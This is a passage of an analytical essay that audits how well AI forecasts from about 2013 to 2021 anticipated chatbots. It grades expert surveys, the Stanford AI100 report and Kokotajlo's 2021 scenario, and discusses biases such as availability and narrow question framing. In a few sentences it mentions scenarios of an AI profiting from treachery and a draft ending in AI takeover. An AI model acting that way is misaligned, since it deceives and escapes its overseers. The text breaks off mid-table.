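Household robots did come late, as Moravec's paradox implied. To load a dishwasher, a robot must recognise a wet glass among plates, grip it without dropping or breaking it, and put it somewhere the robot has not seen before. Anyone who accepted the paradox in 2013 would have doubted that the jobs of cooks and cleaners were among the easiest to automate.

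It's much less clear that the paradox predicted that chatbots would arrive early. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker listed recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question as everyday abilities of a four-year-old that were among the hardest engineering problems. He expected machines to threaten stock analysts before gardeners, cooks and receptionists. He seems to have been right about gardeners and cooks, but he grouped conversation with walking as a hard problem.

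Moravec knew the paradox but still expected practical robots decades before machines that reason like people, because he based his forecasts on the growth of computing power. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted general-purpose robots with roughly the minds of lizards by 2010, mice by 2020 and monkeys by 2030, and human-like reasoning only around 2040.

The evolutionary explanation also fits perception poorly. Vision is ancient, so it should have been among the last skills that machines acquired, yet neural networks became good at recognising images several years before they could hold a conversation.

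A better explanation is the supply of training data. The web contains an enormous amount of text that people wrote for their own reasons, but there was no similar record of how hands move. In 2023, more than 20 institutions pooled their robot recordings in a project called Open X-Embodiment, which gave them about a million episodes. OpenAI's early goals included a housework robot, but it had closed its robotics team by 2021. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said a shortage of data had held the work back.

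This also explains why robotaxis arrived after chatbots but before household robots. A company can collect driving data by paying people to drive cars fitted with cameras, and a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake. Moravec's argument explains much less well why driving came before housework, since both depend on evolutionarily old skills.

Two practical differences also help chatbots reach the public before robots. Once a chatbot exists, serving another million people requires more computing power but no new machines in their homes. A chatbot can also be useful while it is still unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes a lawyer who gave a court references to cases that ChatGPT had invented. The mistake was embarrassing and costly for him, but a self-driving car that made errors as often would kill people.

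Planners knew much of this in 2016. The Stanford panel wrote that deep learning had not yet had much effect on robotics because large labelled data sets were so hard to collect, and that reliable hardware was expensive. It correctly inferred from this that progress in the home would be slow. To predict fast progress in conversation, the panel would also have had to believe that a model could learn to converse from ordinary, unlabelled text, which few people did. The data explanation therefore accounts for early chatbots only in hindsight.

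### The oldest scenario in AI

One could argue that the scenarios missed little, since the field began with conversation. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machine intelligence by whether a judge, exchanging typed messages, could tell a machine from a person. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning keywords from a user's messages into questions. Weizenbaum was shocked by how enthusiastic users were about a program that understood nothing they typed.

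The idea was also well funded shortly before ChatGPT. Grudin (2023), in *ChatGPT and Chat History*, describes a wave of chatbots that began in August 2015, when Facebook announced M, an assistant that would buy things, arrange travel and book restaurants. Microsoft, IBM and others launched tools for building similar bots, and by the end of 2017 there were about a million bots worldwide.

Late in 2016 the consultancy Gartner also predicted that 80 per cent of new business applications would use chatbots by 2020. It predicted that by 2021 more than half of large companies would spend more on making bots than on making ordinary mobile apps, and that chatbots would become the face of AI.

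The chatbot boom then ended. Facebook had used people to finish the tasks that M's software could not, hoping to study these exceptions and automate them, but there were too many. It shut M down in January 2018. Reportedly, 70 per cent of the bots on its Messenger service could not answer simple questions. Grudin, whose own team built a bot that year that failed, calls Gartner's projections "hopelessly exaggerated".

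Bots made for companionship did better. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because users had taught it to post offensive messages, but its successor Zo attracted more than a million people, some of whom chatted for hours. In China, Microsoft's XiaoIce reportedly had hundreds of millions of users, published a book of poems and presented a weather forecast on television. Many people were therefore already talking to software before 2022, and XiaoIce's reported audience is the best evidence for the view that planners had been warned.

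These precedents still differ from ChatGPT in a way that would have changed plans. Grudin sorts the older products by breadth and depth. Siri and Alexa responded to almost anything, but usually for only one to three exchanges. A pizza company's bot could only complete orders. Companions such as Zo discussed any topic at length, but few people relied on them for work. Zo remembered nothing from one day to the next, and Microsoft never found a way to make money from it.

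ChatGPT was as broad as a companion chatbot and competent enough to be useful. It also largely avoided the problem that had caused M to fail. OpenAI didn't have to write a procedure for each kind of request, because the model could work out many tasks from the user's instructions.

Specialists had also come to dismiss chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who wrote shortly before ChatGPT that internet chatbots were mostly canned scripts like ELIZA's and "are not AI". He was right about most of the bots he had in mind. A planner who consulted experts around 2019 would have heard that chatbots had long been disappointing, and the experts would have had good evidence for saying so.

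So the objection is correct that the idea of a talking machine was already on record. But planners did not anticipate that such a machine would reach the public before robots, how general it would be, or how quickly people would adopt it.

### Grades

The table uses a broad description that includes the order and a detailed one that adds generality and speed. Gartner's predictions are the ones Grudin lists.

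| Document | Broad: conversational software, not a robot or a car, becomes the AI that most people know | Detailed: one general-purpose chatbot, open to anyone with a browser, gains 100 million users within months |
|---|---|---|
| AI100 (2016) | Present in the wrong form or order | Absent |
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | Present in the wrong form or order | Absent |
| McKinsey (2017) | Present with the wrong date | Absent |
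| Gartner (2016) | Anticipated | Present in the wrong form or order |

McKinsey's broad grade is generous, since it estimated AI's abilities, not what the public would notice. A strict coder might also give Gartner the grade for a wrong date, because chatbots became the best-known form of AI a year or two after 2021.

The predictions that earn the best grades looked foolish by 2018. A company that followed Gartner's advice in 2016 would have hired a team to script a bot for each task, and would probably have disbanded the team within two years. Gartner correctly predicted what people would want but was wrong about the technology that would supply it. Daniel Kokotajlo also included chatbots in his 2021 scenario, but he published it after GPT-3 appeared and so had much better technology to extrapolate from.

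The Stanford panel's narrower forecast, that household robots would stay confined to a few simple jobs, counts as "anticipated", and it would have saved money for a planner who relied on it.

Its errors mattered most for institutions that expected to choose when to adopt AI. The education chapter said that schools had been slow to adopt AI because they lacked funds and evidence that it helped students learn. That made sense for tutoring software, which a school has to buy. But pupils could use ChatGPT for homework on the day it came out, without their school buying anything. New York City's schools blocked it on their networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and lifted the block in May.

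The panel's advice on regulation had a similar weakness. The panel described an American system in which separate agencies oversee medical devices, drones and financial trading, and its main worked example was who should be liable when a driverless car crashes. A government that had prepared sector by sector would have had one obvious regulator for cars, but no office clearly responsible for a chatbot that may give medical advice, draft contracts and tutor children.

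## Forecasts that did contain parts of what happened

A few months before Stanford's panel published its report, 352 machine-learning researchers answered a survey about the future of AI, and their forecasts have held up much better than the panel's. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026, which has also held up well. Several people had argued even earlier that a system could learn a great deal by predicting text. Someone arguing that forecasters missed little could cite these documents, which together mention most of what happened.

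### The 2016 survey of researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21 per cent replied. The team asked when each of 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent saw only some of the milestones, but at least 24 people saw each one.

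Grace and colleagues asked for dates in some questions and probabilities in others. The two kinds of answer should have matched but often didn't. Patrick Levermore (2023), who later scored the forecasts, gives the example of AI writing a song good enough for the US top 40. Respondents who named a date gave this an even chance of happening within ten years, while those who named a probability gave it 27.5 per cent. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer, but Levermore used only the dates.

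| Milestone | Years from 2016 until an even chance | Met by February 2023, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Answer easily searchable questions better than an expert | 5 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 5.5 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 7 | No |
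| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 10 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | No |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 50 | No |

Levermore estimated that the respondents' probabilities implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would be met by early 2023. He judged that ten had been, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 15. That is close for a forecast made nearly seven years earlier, before the transformer existed.

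Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. His first version gave 0.19, but he changed two of his judgements after a reader questioned them. He withdrew StarCraft II and added the ability to explain moves in a game.

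The score looks less impressive next to a simple alternative. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10, 50 or 90 per cent, which put 24 milestones at 10 per cent, seven at 50 and one at 90. Six of the 24 had happened, three of the seven, and the one. The score is therefore

(18 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) / 32 ≈ 0.21

A forecaster who knew that AI would reach about nine milestones, but not which ones, and so gave each a 28 per cent chance would have scored 0.216. The rounding is slightly unfair to the respondents, but they seem to have been good at predicting how many milestones AI would reach and not very good at predicting which.

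Levermore is more positive. When he shuffled the forecast dates among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled the dates only once, and shuffling tends to worsen the score sharply because it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong milestones.

The respondents overestimated progress in games and robotics relative to language, much as OpenAI's founders and Stanford's panel did in the same year. Of the six milestones rated at 10 per cent that happened anyway, five involved speech, language or code. The four rated at 50 per cent that had not happened were StarCraft II, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry.

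The grading may explain part of this pattern. Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly achieved, and by 2023 hardly anyone was working on Angry Birds. He guessed that the top laboratories would have had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of reaching two of four such milestones if they had tried.

The respondents also benefited from being graded in 2023, when the mathematics milestones counted in their favour because they had predicted that none would be reached by then. AI systems now prove research-level theorems, about three decades before the averaged forecast of 43 years. Even people who follow AI closely have found this hard to predict. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but a run of new theorems made her reconsider within months, as she describes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*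 (2026).

### Whether the experts were surprised

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander begins by praising the respondents. By his count, they expected six milestones too early and six too late, as one would hope from unbiased forecasters. He was especially impressed that in 2016 they predicted AI would be able to write a high-school essay in 2023, the year he thought it first could.

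That example depends on which answers one uses. The date questions gave seven years, but Grace and colleagues published an average of 9.6 years, or 2026. Graders also disagree about whether the milestone was met. Levermore graded it as not met because he found no convincing case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. He calculated in the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that counting it as met would raise the respondents' Brier score to 0.24. Giving each of the 32 milestones a 28 per cent probability would then have scored about 0.23, slightly better than the experts.

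The rest of Alexander's essay undermines his praise. Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and none came on time or later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so early.

Some of those milestones had already happened. The program Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. The respondents may have been confused by a question about something that already existed. But Alexander also reports that about three months after the survey, ChatGPT met five new milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

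He suggests that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. If researchers always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, they will be right if someone happens to ask them six years beforehand. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. This is half the shift expected if respondents always gave the same number of years rather than sticking to a date.

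This explanation fits the years up to 2022 better than those up to 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports on a similar survey from late 2019, in which the expected dates of several near-term milestones had moved closer. So researchers sometimes respond to evidence. Still, Alexander's explanation makes the accuracy of the 2016 survey look at least partly lucky, as he said himself when commenting on Levermore's scoring.

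Cotra, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *Language models surprised us*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that language models had surprised experts. Her best evidence comes from a forecasting contest Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Experienced forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise from 7 per cent to about 13 per cent by June 2022, and thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, they expected 57 per cent and the best model got 68 per cent.

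The MATH result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to, as Cotra acknowledges in a footnote. The paper reporting 50 per cent appeared one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7 per cent, and the best unpublished one about 20. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecast would have looked fairly good. But the forecasters had also expected scores to reach 52 per cent only in 2025, which was three years too late.

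A larger tournament in 2022, with 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on other forecasting questions), supports Cotra. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with results up to 2025. The experts gave the outcomes that occurred on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

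These forecasters' pessimism seems to have been specific to AI, since they were too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Alexander and Cotra agree on most of the facts, including that the 2016 respondents were well calibrated overall and the 2022 respondents were not. So the 2016 survey is good evidence that researchers could judge the general pace of AI, but poor evidence that they foresaw language models. Even researchers who had seen GPT-3 underestimated what its successors would do.

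### What the survey could not score

Levermore could grade only the milestones on the list. Grace's team wrote its questions after interviewing machine-learning researchers, so the list reflects what people in the field were thinking about in 2016. Eight of the 32 milestones involve games. None covers a system learning a new task from instructions or the number of people who would use AI.

The list also treats each milestone as a separate achievement. Elsewhere in the survey, the team asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they didn't ask about anything in between, such as a single system that would reach several of the milestones at once. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues had a similar gap.

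The missing question also affects the statistics. When one product meets five milestones, those milestones are hardly independent tests of the forecasters. If Levermore had graded the survey in October 2022, before ChatGPT, he would probably have found five or six milestones met instead of ten, and the respondents would have looked too optimistic.

Even if the respondents had dated all 32 milestones correctly, a planner would have known when AI would answer factual questions and when it would write simple code, but not that both abilities would arrive in one chatbot anyone could use.

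### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021) comes much closer to describing such a product. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact to write what would follow in 2023, and continued this way to 2026.

In his scenario, companies in 2022 train models about as large as GPT-3 on images as well as text, then adjust them to answer questions or chat. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun, though intellectuals consider them shallow. Excitement becomes "insane" in 2023. By 2024 China and the United States are using export controls to fight over computer chips, and developers are getting models to write notes to themselves while they work, though the models are easily distracted. In 2025 developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer before they answer. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful for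 serious work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly.

Kokotajlo used "bureaucracies" to mean several copies of a model dividing up a task. One copy might take the user's request and pass part of it to another that can shop online. Developers now call these arrangements agent teams or scaffolds. The notes to self he described are close to the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI trained o1 to produce in 2024. The story also correctly forecast that researchers would set up situations in which an AI could profit from treachery, get confusing results, and argue about what they mean.

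The grader in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* used Arb's scale to score every prediction up to 2024.

| Year in the story | Predictions graded | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The bottom row of the published table has 8 and 6 instead of 9 and 7 because of an addition error. The share of correct predictions falls from 78 per cent in the first year to 44 per cent in the third. The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo predicted technical matters better than AI's effects on society.

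Some of the grades are debatable. The grader rated the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo reviews his own story, counts the same claim among those that did not come true, because companies trained some bigger models that year.

In the interview, Kokotajlo calls his forecast of how AI agents would be created "totally wrong". He had expected developers to train language models on games, above all Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he had forecast, but developers created useful agents by training them on mathematics, programming and web research instead.

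Kokotajlo had seen GPT-3 and understood that language models would lead, and he was right that developers would combine them with reinforcement learning. But he expected the training to come from games, which repeated the error from 2016. He also imagined assistants that played video games with their users, and now says he should have estimated the cost of having a model process so many images.

Kokotajlo thinks he "basically missed" on propaganda. In his story, political groups use AI to shape opinion so effectively that by 2026 the internet has split into separate territories, each with its own censorship. He says the effect may have been smaller than he feared or just hard to see. The subject takes up much of his text for 2024 and 2026, so a planner who divided a budget proportionally would have spent a lot on a problem that is still hard to detect.

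He also expected new chip plants to ease the chip shortage by 2024. Most of the plants were late, and the shortage got worse. But he does not accept that he was generally too optimistic about how fast AI would spread. More people use chatbots than he predicted.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story anticipated the main steps from GPT-3 to AI assistants but got much of the surrounding world wrong. Alexander was more generous in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presented Kokotajlo's later scenario. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in the 2021 story, then listed several exceptions, but the mixed verdict is fairer. Kokotajlo says he reasoned out each "obvious next step" and was lucky with the exact years.

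Kokotajlo's unpublished draft for 2027 ended with AI taking over. He later remarked that many readers who expected powerful AI to be decades away had found the published part plausible. Since readers with very different views of the long run could accept the same story about the next five years, its success up to 2026 does not show which of them is right about what follows.

### Earlier arguments for learning by prediction

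GPT-3 was already over a year old when Kokotajlo was writing in August 2021, so he could not have missed the rise of language models or in-context learning. Only older documents can show whether anyone foresaw these developments.

The best-known forecast of this kind is probably a comparison that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, used in his talks in 2016. If intelligence were a cake, he said, most of it would be unsupervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. Learning from labelled examples would be the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. He argued that a reward gives a system a few bits of information once in a while, whereas predicting the next frames of a video gives it millions.

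Developers now train models in that order. The comparison was also prominent, since LeCun presented it in a keynote at one of the field's main conferences. But his favourite example was video, and he later became one of the best-known sceptics about language models as a route to human-level AI. Someone who took the comparison seriously in 2016 would have funded the right kind of learning but probably looked for results in video rather than language.

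Other researchers did concentrate on text. In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of artificial intelligence, arguing that predicting text as well as people do would require much of what people know. In 2006 Marcus Hutter offered a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. If a language model gives the next piece of text a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it, so a piece with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of one quarter takes two. A model with a lower pretraining loss is therefore a better compressor.

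The idea behind the Hutter Prize was right, but its rules discouraged the approach that eventually worked. They counted the size of the decompression program as part of the compressed file, so GPT-2, whose weights take up several gigabytes, could never have won a contest to shrink 100 megabytes. A planner who followed the prize would have seen small, clever programs improve by a few per cent at a time.

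After OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a forum user called Gurkenglas wrote a short post, *Implications of GPT-2*. Gurkenglas suggested having a future version write one side of a conversation while a human judge wrote the other. If the judge could not tell the model from a human, people could use it to simulate a large team of AI safety researchers, because generating text takes far less compute than training the model. Gurkenglas also noted that such a system would not automatically pursue a goal of its own and did not look like Drexler's AI services.

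Gurkenglas got a lot right in a few sentences, 15 months before GPT-3, but wrote only that such a use would not be surprising and gave no date. At least one reader doubted whether GPT-2 was a step in that direction.

In May 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued at greater length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a model first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then grammar. After that, it can reduce its loss only by learning harder things, such as what a character knows or how an argument should end. GPT-3's loss was still falling as its developers added computing power, so Gwern expected larger models to keep gaining abilities, and criticised most laboratories for not taking this seriously. The essay is a good guide to the next few years, but it came out with GPT-3 and was partly a reaction to it.

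The table grades these documents on the three developments examined so far.

| Document | Systems trained on text take the lead | A model picks up new tasks from its input | A general chatbot reaches the public quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text compression (1999 and 2006) | Present in the wrong form or order | Absent | Absent |
| LeCun's cake (2016) | Present in the wrong form or order | Absent | Absent |
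| Grace and colleagues' survey (2016) | Present in the wrong form or order | Absent | Absent |
| *Implications of GPT-2* (2019) | Anticipated | Mentioned in passing | Absent |
| Gwern's essay (2020) | Written after the event | Written after the event | Absent |
| *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | Written after the event | Written after the event | Present with the wrong date |

Kokotajlo's forecast is graded as having the wrong date because he expected hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, and ChatGPT alone had that many by 2025. Some coders would grade it more generously. The Gurkenglas post gets the best grade for the first development, but planners were less likely to have read it than any of the other documents.

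### How many forecasters would be right by luck

People find documents like these by looking back from the outcome. If enough people make enough different claims, some will be right even if nobody has any skill.

Suppose each forecaster makes five independent claims, and one who is guessing has a 30 per cent chance of being right about each. The chance that a particular guesser gets all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. The chance that at least one guesser gets all five right depends on how many guessers there are.

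| Number of guessers | Chance that at least one gets all five right |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5% |
| 200 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

A perfect record is still some evidence of skill. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 forecasters have real skill and are right 70 per cent of the time. On average, 3.4 of them (20 × 0.7⁵) and 2.4 of the 980 guessers will get all five claims right. A forecaster with a perfect record then has about a 59 per cent chance of being skilled, compared with 2 per cent for one picked at random. With ten claims each, that chance would be 99 per cent, although more often than not nobody would have a perfect record.

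People wrote thousands of forum posts and comments about AI in those years, and nobody has reread most of them, so an auditor should expect to find a few good guesses like the one by Gurkenglas. That post shows that the idea was available, but it's very weak evidence that its writer could have predicted the next development as well.

Kokotajlo's story is harder to explain as luck, because few people wrote anything like it. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) had invited others to spend two days writing future histories and criticising each other's, and AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) kept a collection of such stories. He also challenged future critics to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate. If there were only about 20 serious rivals, an outstanding result is unlikely to be chance. Grading the whole collection on the same scale,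 including the forgotten stories, could test this.

His 35 predictions are not independent, though. If language models keep improving, chatbots, excitement, investment and a contest over chips all become likely. The story may contain only five or six independent predictions. If so, the numbers in the example are more accurate than a calculation with 35 claims would be.

### Recognising a good forecaster in advance

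For planning, whether somebody was right matters less than whether a planner could have known whom to believe. The obvious way to judge forecasters is by their past records. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes this easy by publishing about ten predictions a year and grading the previous ones. Its own team graded 33 of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, but readers can check each verdict.

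A planner who chose forecasters by past record in 2021 would probably have turned to superforecasters. They predicted a score of 13 per cent on the MATH benchmark, and in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI by more than the subject experts did. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, notes that skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another, which may explain these results.

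Alexander found a similar weakness at Metaculus, a forecasting website that gives more weight to people with good records. Its forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on AI questions, but by less than on questions in general. The site's estimate for an early form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then fell again in 2022.

AI expertise is not a reliable sign of an accurate forecast either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from other people's. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all subjects, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their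 views on long-term risks. Taking the median of many forecasts did help, but it tends to remove the unusual views that a planner would have needed here.

Planners could instead judge the reasoning, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *On being wrong about AI* why this is difficult. He acknowledges that Ray Kurzweil foresaw the growth of neural networks better than most experts, but Kurzweil's dates seemed so absurdly precise that Aaronson could not believe they came from a sound method. The AI researcher Peter Norvig commented that he also doubted Kurzweil's arguments, but admitted that Kurzweil's predictions had been better than his own.

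In 2014, Aaronson himself thought that someone could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts were not trying this, and assumed that they had a good reason. The learning theorist Misha Belkin replied that the theory of the time did suggest such progress was impossible with any foreseeable method. A planner who asked the best-informed people would have heard them argue confidently, and wrongly, that it could not be done.

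Kokotajlo's reasoning was easier to check because he started from GPT-3 and described each step. Some readers took his story seriously before ChatGPT came out. About 20 forum posts and comments had linked to it by then, some in lists of recommended reading. These links are good evidence that the story influenced people worried about AI risk, but they don't show that any government or large company planned around it.

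Rankings made at the time would be better evidence. If participants in the 2021 workshop had ranked each other's stories by plausibility, and the top-ranked stories had turned out to be the most accurate, planners would have reason to trust such judgements. It is too late to collect those rankings now, because people's knowledge of what happened would bias them. An auditor could ask a language model trained only on text from before August 2021 to rank the stories, though success would show only that the information was available, not that a busy official would have used it. To test whether people can recognise good scenarios in advance, planners could have readers rank current scenarios now, then check both the scenarios and the rankings against events in a few years.

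## Why scenario writers left these developments out

In 2016 a planner could not easily tell which forecasters to believe, but could have checked how a scenario set was built. The missed developments point to several faults that leave signs in a document. Nobody has tested whether sets with these signs omit more than sets without them, so an auditor should treat a sign as a reason to look harder, not as proof of an omission.

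### Extending the technique that leads today

People tend to judge an event likely if they can easily imagine it or recall an example, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) illustrate it with Robert Kates's 1962 research on flood plain residents. Managers there seemed to worry only about losses no larger than those from recent floods, and people struggled to picture a flood that had never happened.

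AI researchers in 2016 had just watched AlphaGo win, and games featured heavily in both OpenAI's goals and that year's survey of researchers.

This fault shows when the distant scenarios rely on a more powerful version of the technique in this year's news. An auditor can test for it by supposing that a different technique takes the lead and counting how many scenarios still make sense. If none do, the scenarios all describe the same technical future, perhaps at different speeds.

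Extrapolating from the leading technique can work well, as it mostly did for Kokotajlo in 2021. But a scenario set can include more than one future, and in 2016 writers could have based a second scenario on LeCun's argument for learning by prediction.

### Having no name for a category

Planners often build scenarios by combining existing categories. A kind of system that has no name cannot appear in their tables or surveys, and people tend to put it in the closest category they have. The *Simulators* essay similarly criticized attempts to fit GPT into Bostrom's classes.

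In-context learning is probably the clearest case. The 2018 survey had no separate category for systems that can switch tasks without new training, so respondents could not give a view on them.

A category is too coarse if it covers two systems that call for different preparations. An auditor can find such categories by asking two people to independently sort a dozen recent AI systems into the document's categories. The systems they disagree about or can't place show where the categories are too coarse.

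Researchers in meta-learning had been discussing systems that learn with fixed weights since at least 2001, so planners could have found the idea even though nobody had yet coined the word for it. They would have had to compare their categories with those in technical papers, which is tedious but feasible.

### Letting the questions fix the answers

A survey's questions limit its answers. The 2018 survey, for example, did not ask about a single system able to do half of human tasks. The threshold in a question can also exclude a development. The 2016 and 2018 surveys both asked mostly when AI would match or beat people. In a reply to *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, one reader argued that people discussing AI risk had paid too little attention to AI that is worse than people but much cheaper. The reader compared such AI to machine-made T-shirts, which are worse than tailored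 clothes but far more common. AI art might be worse than the work of an average artist but still spread everywhere because it costs pennies.

If the reader is right, the date when AI matches an expert is a poor guide to when people will start using it. ChatGPT fits this argument well, since it became popular while its answers still contained made-up facts.

Nearly all of the 32 milestones in the survey by Grace's team have a human-level threshold, and the survey included no open question. Fixed questions are useful because they let researchers compare answers from different years, but the team could have kept its milestones and also asked respondents which important development was missing.

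### Changing the technology but not the people

Gloor's diagnosis began with his own forecasts about COVID-19. He had expected lockdowns to cause larger differences between countries than they did, because he had not allowed for people voluntarily avoiding infection once they read about crowded hospitals. He calls the future he had predicted "incongruent" because its hospitals are full and everyone knows somebody with the virus, yet people go to restaurants as usual.

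Gloor describes two incongruent futures for AI, in which the technology changes but the people around it carry on as before. In one, a system like ChatGPT exists but causes no stir among people who were not already worried about AI. In the other, general AI turns out to be easier to build than AI that is superhuman at everything, but profit-seeking companies never make a habit of releasing their models widely.

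Another reader replied that two of Gloor's examples, the pandemic and the public reaction to ChatGPT, show "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how strongly people will respond to dangers they can see. The term does not fit Gloor's example about companies, which kept releasing models because it was profitable. A planner in 2016 who corrected only for sleepwalk bias might have expected companies to be more cautious and made a worse forecast. It is safer to ask what each group would gain or lose by changing its behaviour.

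People's responses can reverse the effect of a change. Slovic and colleagues list failing to anticipate how people will react to safety measures among the ways experts misjudge risk. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before.

Some scenario writers overlooked how people would respond to AI. The Stanford panel, for example, considered what schools would do with AI but not what their pupils would do. In documents with this fault, AI improves every few years while companies, laws and habits stay as they were at the time of writing. For each new capability, an auditor can check whether the writers considered who would sell it, who would use it without permission and who would try to stop them.

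Gloor tentatively recommends writing detailed scenarios, because someone who has to describe daily life during a pandemic is more likely to notice that people would change their behaviour. Kokotajlo's 2021 story somewhat supports this, since it included public and political reactions to AI, though not always the right ones. Writing in detail seems to remind authors that society will react, but it doesn't seem to make them much better at predicting how.

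### Staying within the commission

Whoever commissions a report usually decides its period, place and subject. The Stanford panel's subject was a North American city. The panel divided that subject into domains, which left no chapter for a general-purpose product.

Limits on scope make the work manageable, but they cause problems when readers use the document as a general picture of the future of AI. The warning signs are a narrow scope stated near the beginning, no list of exclusions, and conclusions about AI as a whole.

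The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others. OpenAI's founders chose their own goals in 2016 and still did not expect language models to lead, so the Stanford report would probably have missed ChatGPT even with a wider commission.

### The car that will not start

Readers of a scenario set may be bad at noticing what is missing and allowing for it, judging by experiments that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. The researchers used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use such trees to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear plants, but this one showed why a car might not start.

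The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each listed more specific causes, such as loose terminals or an empty tank. The seventh branch was "All Other Problems". The researchers showed the full tree to 93 people and gave two smaller groups trees with three of the named branches removed. In the instructions, they warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Everyone then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

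People who saw a full diagram of the causes of car failure attributed 19.5 per cent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 per cent to the ignition, 5.1 per cent to mischief and 7.8 per cent to other problems. Leaving a cause off the diagram does not make it less common, so people whose diagram lacked the first three causes should have attributed about 46.8 per cent of failures to other problems, but they attributed 14 per cent.

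The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column shows how much of the missing branches' share people moved to "other".

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people gave | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
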